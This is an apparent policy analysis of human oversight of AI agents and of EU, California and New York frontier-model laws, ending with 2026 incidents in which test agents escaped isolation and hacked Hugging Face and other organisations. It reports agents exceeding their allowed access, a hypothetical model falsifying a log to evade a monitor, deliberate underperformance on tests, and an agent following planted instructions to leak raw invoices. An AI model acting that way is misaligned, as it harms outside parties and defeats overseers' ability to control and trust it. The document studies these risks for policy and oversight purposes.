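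The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one of two experiments with the same design, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. Explaining the AI's output or showing its confidence level made no significant difference on average. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies on overseers being able to interpret a system's output.

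If this pattern holds, human overseers will add less accuracy as AI improves, because the AI will more often outperform them. But raising average accuracy is not the main reason the law requires oversight. A hospital might accept a few more small errors from a pharmacist who overrules good AI advice if she also stops a prescription that would have killed someone. The meta-analysis measured overall performance, so it provides little evidence about rare, serious errors.

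### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The European Commission's research centre ran an experiment closer to the cases Article 14 covers, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 members of the public did timed addition and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would pay back. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany then chose whom to hire or lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned money according to how well one of their choices had performed.

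About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI they favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI they favoured men and chose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

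Simple deference does not explain this, because the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they overrode the AI no more often when it was unfair. In follow-up interviews, some said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concluded that human oversight alone "is insufficient to prevent discrimination".

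The task was artificial, since real recruiters know more about an applicant than six characteristics. But the study supports checking the overall pattern of decisions as well as individual ones, because choosing one man over one woman is rarely suspicious in itself.

### People supervising agents

Experiments with AI agents are newer and mostly smaller. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but fixed just 28 of 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

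Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Participants spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the mistake and about six on those where they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants readily noticed a problem when an automatic check visibly failed, so their main difficulty was knowing when to look for one.

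In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval prompts on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Following instructions hidden in a supplier's note, the agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

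People approved 55% of the harmful requests with a conventional prompt and 32.5% with a full log of what the agent had done. They approved 24.2% with a third display, which repeated the user's original instructions and showed where the contents of the file came from, although the difference from the log could be due to chance. The extra information took time to read, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 with the third display.

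People without technical jobs did no better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of these. A second group could set rules in advance, but mostly chose the rule "ask me", then approved so many requests that they blocked only about 40%. For a third group, an AI model screened the actions first. It referred all seven to the participants, who approved almost half of them. All three groups reported feeling in control. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want a lounge pass, but 12 of the 34 people who reviewed every action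 let the agent permanently delete a work timesheet.

Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display on 12 people checking an agent's answers. Participants found errors faster than with the old display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's method looked reasonable.

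Overseers do worst when the agent misleads them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had turned against them. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts in the field were more easily fooled than non-experts. The study concerns malicious use, but overseers would face much the same problem with an agent that hid its actions for its own reasons.

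### What repetition does

Laboratory sessions are short, but real overseers may face the same kind of prompt for months. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

The software blog Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic in which people reviewing an AI agent's commands blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers can leave its agent running for longer if they do not have to approve each step.

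Evidence from outside the company supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of the 105, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Fatigue is one explanation for habitual approval. Another, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, is pressure to deliver work on time, which training on automation bias would not relieve.

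### Where people and AI do well together

The strongest favourable evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then two radiologists read each of the highest-scoring scans and one read each of the rest. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

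The trial is much better evidence than a laboratory study with volunteers, because the patients were real and the researchers followed them to see who later developed cancer. But it measured how well radiologists and AI did together, not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Part of the gain presumably came from the AI flagging cancers that a radiologist would have missed.

The Parliament Magazine also mentions drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time and child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on sites designed to manipulate them. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

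The overseers who caught errors could mostly judge the situation for themselves. A radiologist sees the scan and a driver sees the road, but a person approving an agent's email often sees only the request, not the steps behind it. Radiologists also train for years and then answer the same narrow question thousands of times. Later diagnoses can show them what they missed, whereas a recruiter rarely learns that an applicant she rejected would have been excellent.

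How people divide the work with the AI also matters. In the Swedish trial, the hospitals used the AI's scores to decide which cases a second person should check. Some users of coding agents seem to do something similar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code switch on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking each step, although the data do not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

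### How many reviewers an agent needs

Suppose a company's agent takes 20,000 actions a day, of which 20 (one in 1,000) are harmful. A person reviews each action for 30 seconds and catches 70% of the harmful ones. This review time and catch rate are close to what Hossain and colleagues found with their two most detailed displays.

The reviews would take 600,000 seconds, or about 167 hours, a day. If one person can do six hours of careful checking a day, the company would need 28 reviewers. Each day they would stop 14 of the 20 harmful actions and miss six, or about 2,200 a year. If they caught only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, they would miss about 17 of the 20.

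In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best display also refused 14% of harmless requests. At that rate, the company's reviewers would block about 2,800 harmless actions a day, or 200 for every harmful one they stopped. In practice, they would soon learn that almost every request is harmless and refuse far fewer, but they would then probably miss more of the harmful ones.

Reviewing fewer actions is usually better. If *H* is the number of harmful actions, *s* the share of them that reaches a reviewer and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that gets through is *H* × (1 − *s* × *c*). Suppose a filter picks out the 1,000 riskiest actions each day, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones, and two people review them. If they catch 70% of the harmful actions they see, an average of 7.4 get through, compared with 6 if 28 people review every action at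 the same catch rate. If the lighter workload let the two reviewers catch 78%, they would do as well as the 28.

Whether a person catches the error depends on the filter that decides when to call one in. A filter that looked at each action separately would probably let the email to the auditor through, because the harm came from what the agent had put in the file earlier. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that a filter should therefore consider everything the agent has done so far, and call in a person only when that history makes the next step risky.

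### Who takes the blame

A company that needs 28 reviewers to check all of its AI agent's actions may appoint only one, who could check 720 actions a day, or 3.6% of the total. If the agent then does serious damage, the company can still say that a trained person was in charge of it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure and protect the system's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, suddenly leaving the pilots to fly the plane in confusing conditions, but much of the public discussion was about pilot error.

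Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested an innocent man after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of a thief. Officials blamed the people who had used the software. The officers deserved criticism for not investigating further before the arrest, but blaming them drew attention away from the decision to buy and use software that made such mistakes. Green worries that oversight policies make this easier, since an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by saying that a person always checks it.

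In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of marketing. They use "humanwashing" to describe claims that a system is safe because there is a "human in the loop", when nobody has shown that this person affects the outcome.

A court might hold the reviewer, the company or the agent's developer liable. Even if the reviewer isn't held liable, she may lose her job over an action by the agent that she had no time to check.

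### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green proposes that a government agency should have to present evidence that people can oversee an algorithm in its intended setting before adopting it. The public could then examine and challenge that evidence. Walter (2023) similarly argued, in a policy brief on the AI Act written while legislators were still negotiating it, that human overseers should be used only where they have been proven to prevent harm. Article 14 of the Act does not explicitly require providers to measure how many errors overseers catch.

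The insurer could run such a test simply by planting known errors among the hiring agent's decisions, for example by having it reject a few well-qualified fictional applicants, and counting how many the recruiter notices. Airports already test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. The insurer should plant the errors during normal work and at a realistic rate, because a recruiter who expects half the cases to be wrong will check more carefully than usual. It would also need a fair number of errors, because even with 100, a measured catch rate of 70% could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction.

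A good score would apply only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so it would be weak evidence about an agent that behaves in a new way or hides what it is doing. A bad score is easier to interpret because it would show that the insurer needs tighter limits on what the agent can do, a different display, more reviewers or fewer prompts. Until the insurer makes such changes, the recruiter's approval is not a reason to trust the agent.

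## Loss of control in laws on the most capable models

People who supervise an AI agent miss many of its errors, so some lawmakers have put duties on the companies that train the underlying models. Three adopted measures that do this also mention loss of control: the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Under all three, a developer writes a plan for managing the worst risks, follows it, and reports certain incidents to a government office.

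| | EU: Article 55 and the code of practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, with a link to New York |
| Who must have a safety framework | Every provider that follows the code | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
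| Duties apply from | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | General EU directive | Specific protection for safety staff | No rules in the act |
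| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Models used only inside the company | Unclear | Covered | Covered |

### Which developers the laws cover

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The two states set the threshold ten times higher, so only the EU imposes special duties for a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53's total includes any later fine-tuning or other training that materially changes the model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

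In both states, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up below that threshold would have to report incidents and publish some basic facts about its model, but it would not need a safety framework. If it hid an incident, neither state could use these laws' main penalties against it, because they apply only to large developers.

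California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first US state law specifically about frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment, made in March 2026, replaced much of the act's text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). As of 6 December 2026, developers did not yet have any duties under the RAISE Act.

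The amended text from the New York State Senate covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also exempts academic research at the state's universities. California's law has no such geographical limit.

### Who has signed the EU code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The article does not mention loss of control. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models provides the detail, and only its safety and security chapter concerns systemic risk.

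Counts of the signatories vary. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 at the start, and Gardhouse and colleagues later counted 24. In September 2026 the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

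Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the code. Signing makes compliance easier to prove but does not give a company immunity. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. If Meta, which did not sign, sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same Article 55 duties as OpenAI, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

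### What counts as losing control

The EU's definition is the broadest. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that shuts down on command nine times out of ten would arguably fit this definition, since nobody can shut it down reliably.

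The experts list several ways loss of control might happen, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to people changing the model's goals. They define deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", such as when a model notices that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Signatories must always assess loss of control, along with three other specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The definition of loss of control describes a risk, so it applies before anything has gone wrong. But the code is voluntary, and developers that have not signed it may use a different definition.

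California's legislators did not define loss of control, but they included it among the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". This clause would not cover a model that ignored every shutdown command for a week unless it caused injury or death.

The other three kinds of incident are:

- someone gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changing them or taking them without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury;
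- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under two conditions discussed below.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

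New York's legislators adopted the same definitions almost word for word. A developer that classifies an incident under one state's law can therefore use the same classification under the other's.

### The safety frameworks

A developer that signs the EU code must write a safety and security framework before it sells a model. For loss of control and the other specified risks, the developer sets measurable "tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For example, it might set a tier for models that can work for a day on the company's own computers while hiding what they are doing from a monitor. The developer then tests the model, leaves a safety margin in case the tests underestimate the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before it continues to develop,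 use or sell the model.

The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a "model report". The report must list the conditions under which the explanation would stop being valid, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show only flattering examples. The AI Office normally gets the report by the day the model goes on sale, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

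California requires developers to disclose more to the public but less to the government. A large developer must publish its framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its cybersecurity and its response to incidents. Another is the risk from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

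A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. For models it uses internally, it sends a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York's wording is slightly stricter. The developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects, while in California it must describe how it "approaches" them. A developer in California can choose a different reasonable schedule for its internal-use summaries, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The regulator, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, can also add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must register their owners and contact details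 with the office and pay a share of its costs, but this registration is not a safety licence.

### Reports, whistleblowers and fines

The EU code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

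The two American deadlines differ in length and in when they start. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that one has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it cannot gain time by postponing its conclusion.

In California, a frontier developer may not punish or silence "covered employees" who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the law. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but this section of the law does not protect disclosures to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who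 used it. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature removed contractors from the bill's protections. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive applies, and the code adds only that informing staff about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against them are signs of a "healthy risk culture".

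The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.01% of a year's revenue, although separate violations could add up. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. New York's maximum fell just as far, from an original limit of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2025). In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, points out that the law creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

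### A model that deceives its developer

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to run experiments on its own computers. The model is not allowed to connect to the internet, and a monitoring program reads its activity log. To finish a task sooner, the model opens a connection, downloads software and writes a false log entry to hide this from the monitor. Two days later an engineer notices and closes the connection. The episode causes no injury or damage.

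In **California**, the developer probably has to report this within 15 days. The law applies even though the model is unreleased, because it covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, and the official reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm, so they do not apply. The fourth covers a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", and the false log entry fits this well.

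The fourth kind has two conditions. The first is that the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This case meets it because the model was doing ordinary work. The developer would not have to report the same deception if it happened in a test built to provoke it. A test of something else, such as programming skill, would be a weaker reason not to report, because nobody designed it to elicit deception.

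The second condition is harder because the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the legislators did not specify what the increase is relative to. The natural comparison is with the company's own last risk assessment. If that assessment relied on the monitor to keep the model off the internet, the episode shows that the risk is higher than the company thought. The company could still argue that the model only downloaded harmless software, which does not make a disaster with 50 victims more likely. It would have a much better case if the model had only hidden that it skipped a dull test.

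The company makes this judgement first, and if it decides not to report the episode, people outside the company may never learn of it. The episode should still affect the company's next quarterly summary, because its framework has to deal with models that circumvent oversight. A safety employee who thought the decision was wrong could report it to the attorney general.

**New York.** The company would not have to report the incident if it happened in December 2026, because the RAISE Act does not apply until January 2027. From then, the definition gives the same result as California's if the model has some link to New York, such as researchers running it from a Manhattan office. New York's deadline is much shorter. If the engineer understood what had happened at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027, the company would have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell New York and until 19 January to tell California.

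In the EU, the developer probably does not have to file an incident report. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, and none occurred. The code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches might apply if the model had accessed the secure storage holding its own weights. Samwald and colleagues count access to the weights as "(self-)exfiltration" even if the model does not copy them anywhere. A company could reply that the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity breaches and takes precedence over the code's.

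It is also unclear whether the EU rules cover this model, because the Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market. However, its legislators wrote in the preamble that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Signatories of the code also commit to tracking incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development.

The AI Office might still hear about the episode indirectly. Under the code, a signatory may have to update a model's report after a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, even if the near miss involved a different but similar model. If the company already sells a model similar to the unreleased one, it may therefore have to revise that model's report and send the new version to the AI Office. The code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the revision, so this could take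 much longer than 15 days.

The EU's definition of loss of control fits the episode best, but a report is more likely under California's much narrower one. This is because of a single clause about deception in California's law, which has no equivalent among the EU's reporting duties.

### Plans without a standard of safety

The main criticism of these laws is that developers set their own standards. None of the three specifies an acceptable probability of a model escaping its developer's control, or a test the model must pass. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one, as long as the framework addresses the ten subjects. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a developer that promises to stop training whenever a model deceives a monitor takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises to "consider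 appropriate measures".

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability. It found only partial or vague alignment and called the law "foundational but limited".

Lawmakers in both states considered stronger rules. The original RAISE bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had found to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState. The amended act has no such prohibition. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The final law only requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how much those assessors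 were involved.

The EU code is more demanding. A company that signs it must have a "state-of-the-art" framework and justify its risk tiers, and the Commission can reject the justification. But the company still proposes what counts as an acceptable risk, and the AI Office needs enough expert staff to challenge its proposals.

The code also offers little on controlling agents. Its security rules include an appendix of specific measures against model theft, and a developer that departs from these must achieve the same goals another way. The rules on making the model itself behave safely are much looser. They require "appropriate" safeguards and list eight examples. One concerns agents and suggests ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. None of the eight is a way to stop a running agent, although the code's definition of loss of control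 includes the inability to shut down a model.

Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar imbalance. In their view, the code demands extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the EU's approach to oversight suits agents badly. The code makes some allowance for agents that gain new tools after release. Developers must consider the software that others are likely to build around a model, and must update the model report if new tools materially change what the model can do and undermine their case that it is safe. These requirements help the AI Office stay up to date, but give the company running the agent no extra means of control.

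### The case for starting with disclosure

Defenders of these laws reply that nobody yet knows what a good safety standard would be. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the code that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". A legislature could require every model to pass a test for deception, but a model might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasted. The law would then certify the model as safe, and companies would have little reason to look for a better test. A court can decide whether a company published a framework, did what it promised and reported an incident on time. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence that later regulation will need.

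Disclosure alone also puts some pressure on developers. All three regimes penalise misleading information, so a developer that publicly exaggerates its precautions risks a fine. Published frameworks let researchers, customers and journalists compare companies and notice when one weakens a promise.

Uncertainty about methods is a good reason not to write a technical standard for controllable models into a statute now, but a weaker reason for the other things lawmakers left out. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan without knowing which plan is best. California's Assembly committee wanted to wait until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop, but six American developers have since promised to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The uncertainty also does not explain the reduction in fines.

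The plan to collect evidence first also depends on what governments collect, and most of the reporting duties begin only when someone has suffered harm. Regulators will therefore hear little about the failures that come before a disaster. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws. The public will get anonymised, combined figures once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. California's technology department must also advise the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. That advice does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines whether a company must report a model that deceived it.

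## How the law met the AI break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The same summer, an Anthropic model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Governments had to respond to these incidents with laws that mostly cover products already on sale.

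### What happened

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In a report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during tests of their cybersecurity skills. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably referring only to its own customers, since Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

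Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. If so, the break-in was not malicious use, because no person wanted to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted the agents to show their hacking skills inside the test, but the agents used those skills on a real company instead.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. People may not have been watching the agents directly. METR, which tests advanced models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under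 test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Anthropic described a broadly similar case, saying that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

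### The EU's requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

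Virkkunen named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient. A formal request puts more pressure on a company because the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

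On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

The Commission's power to fine model providers began on 2 August 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could object to a fine for anything that was over by then. The Commission would largely avoid this objection if it could show that OpenAI's risk assessment was still inadequate after that date.

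### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

A bigger obstacle is the AI Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they go on the market or into service. The work must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Some lawyers argue that this exclusion puts both incidents outside the Act because they happened during tests. The wording gives them a good deal of support. OpenAI's models were experimental, and the company was evaluating them, which is a kind of testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion.

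The Commission could reply that agents loose on the open internet are in real-world conditions in any ordinary sense. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside the laboratory, so it can say that their accidental escape did not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one.

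People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this argument because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. The word "development" would have very little effect if the Act never applied to that stage. The preamble's statement that these models should always be subject to the relevant obligations also supports the argument. On this view, the Commission would be examining whether a company that already sells such models had properly assessed the dangers of making them, not regulating the test itself.

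OpenAI and Anthropic could dispute this too. "Development" in Article 55 could refer to risks that arise while a company builds a model and remain in it when it goes on sale, such as a hidden flaw from training. Under EU law, a preamble helps to interpret an article but cannot override it.

The lawyers' reading seems stronger for a model that never leaves the laboratory. The Commission has a better case if the company later sells the model or a close relative of it, because the provider must then account for that model's risks, and an escape during testing is relevant evidence. But that assessment would come too late to protect anyone the agents attacked during the test.

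The exemption makes sense for most AI research. A university group that trains a model to classify birdsong should not need a compliance department, because a bad result in its laboratory harms nobody outside. The legislators seem to have assumed that this is true of laboratories in general, but agents that can break out of a laboratory can harm people outside it. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not apply at the stage when a model has the fewest safeguards.

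### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has yet ruled on his allegations.

The suit relies on two laws much older than modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a whole community shares, and lets public officials ask a court to end it. A typical case might involve a factory that pollutes a river.

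Bonta's argument under the Unfair Competition Law rests partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments strong enough to contain the models. The state says these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. This argument does not depend on whether the models were on sale, because OpenAI made the assurances to customers of products it was already selling. It would be less useful against a company that had made no such assurances.

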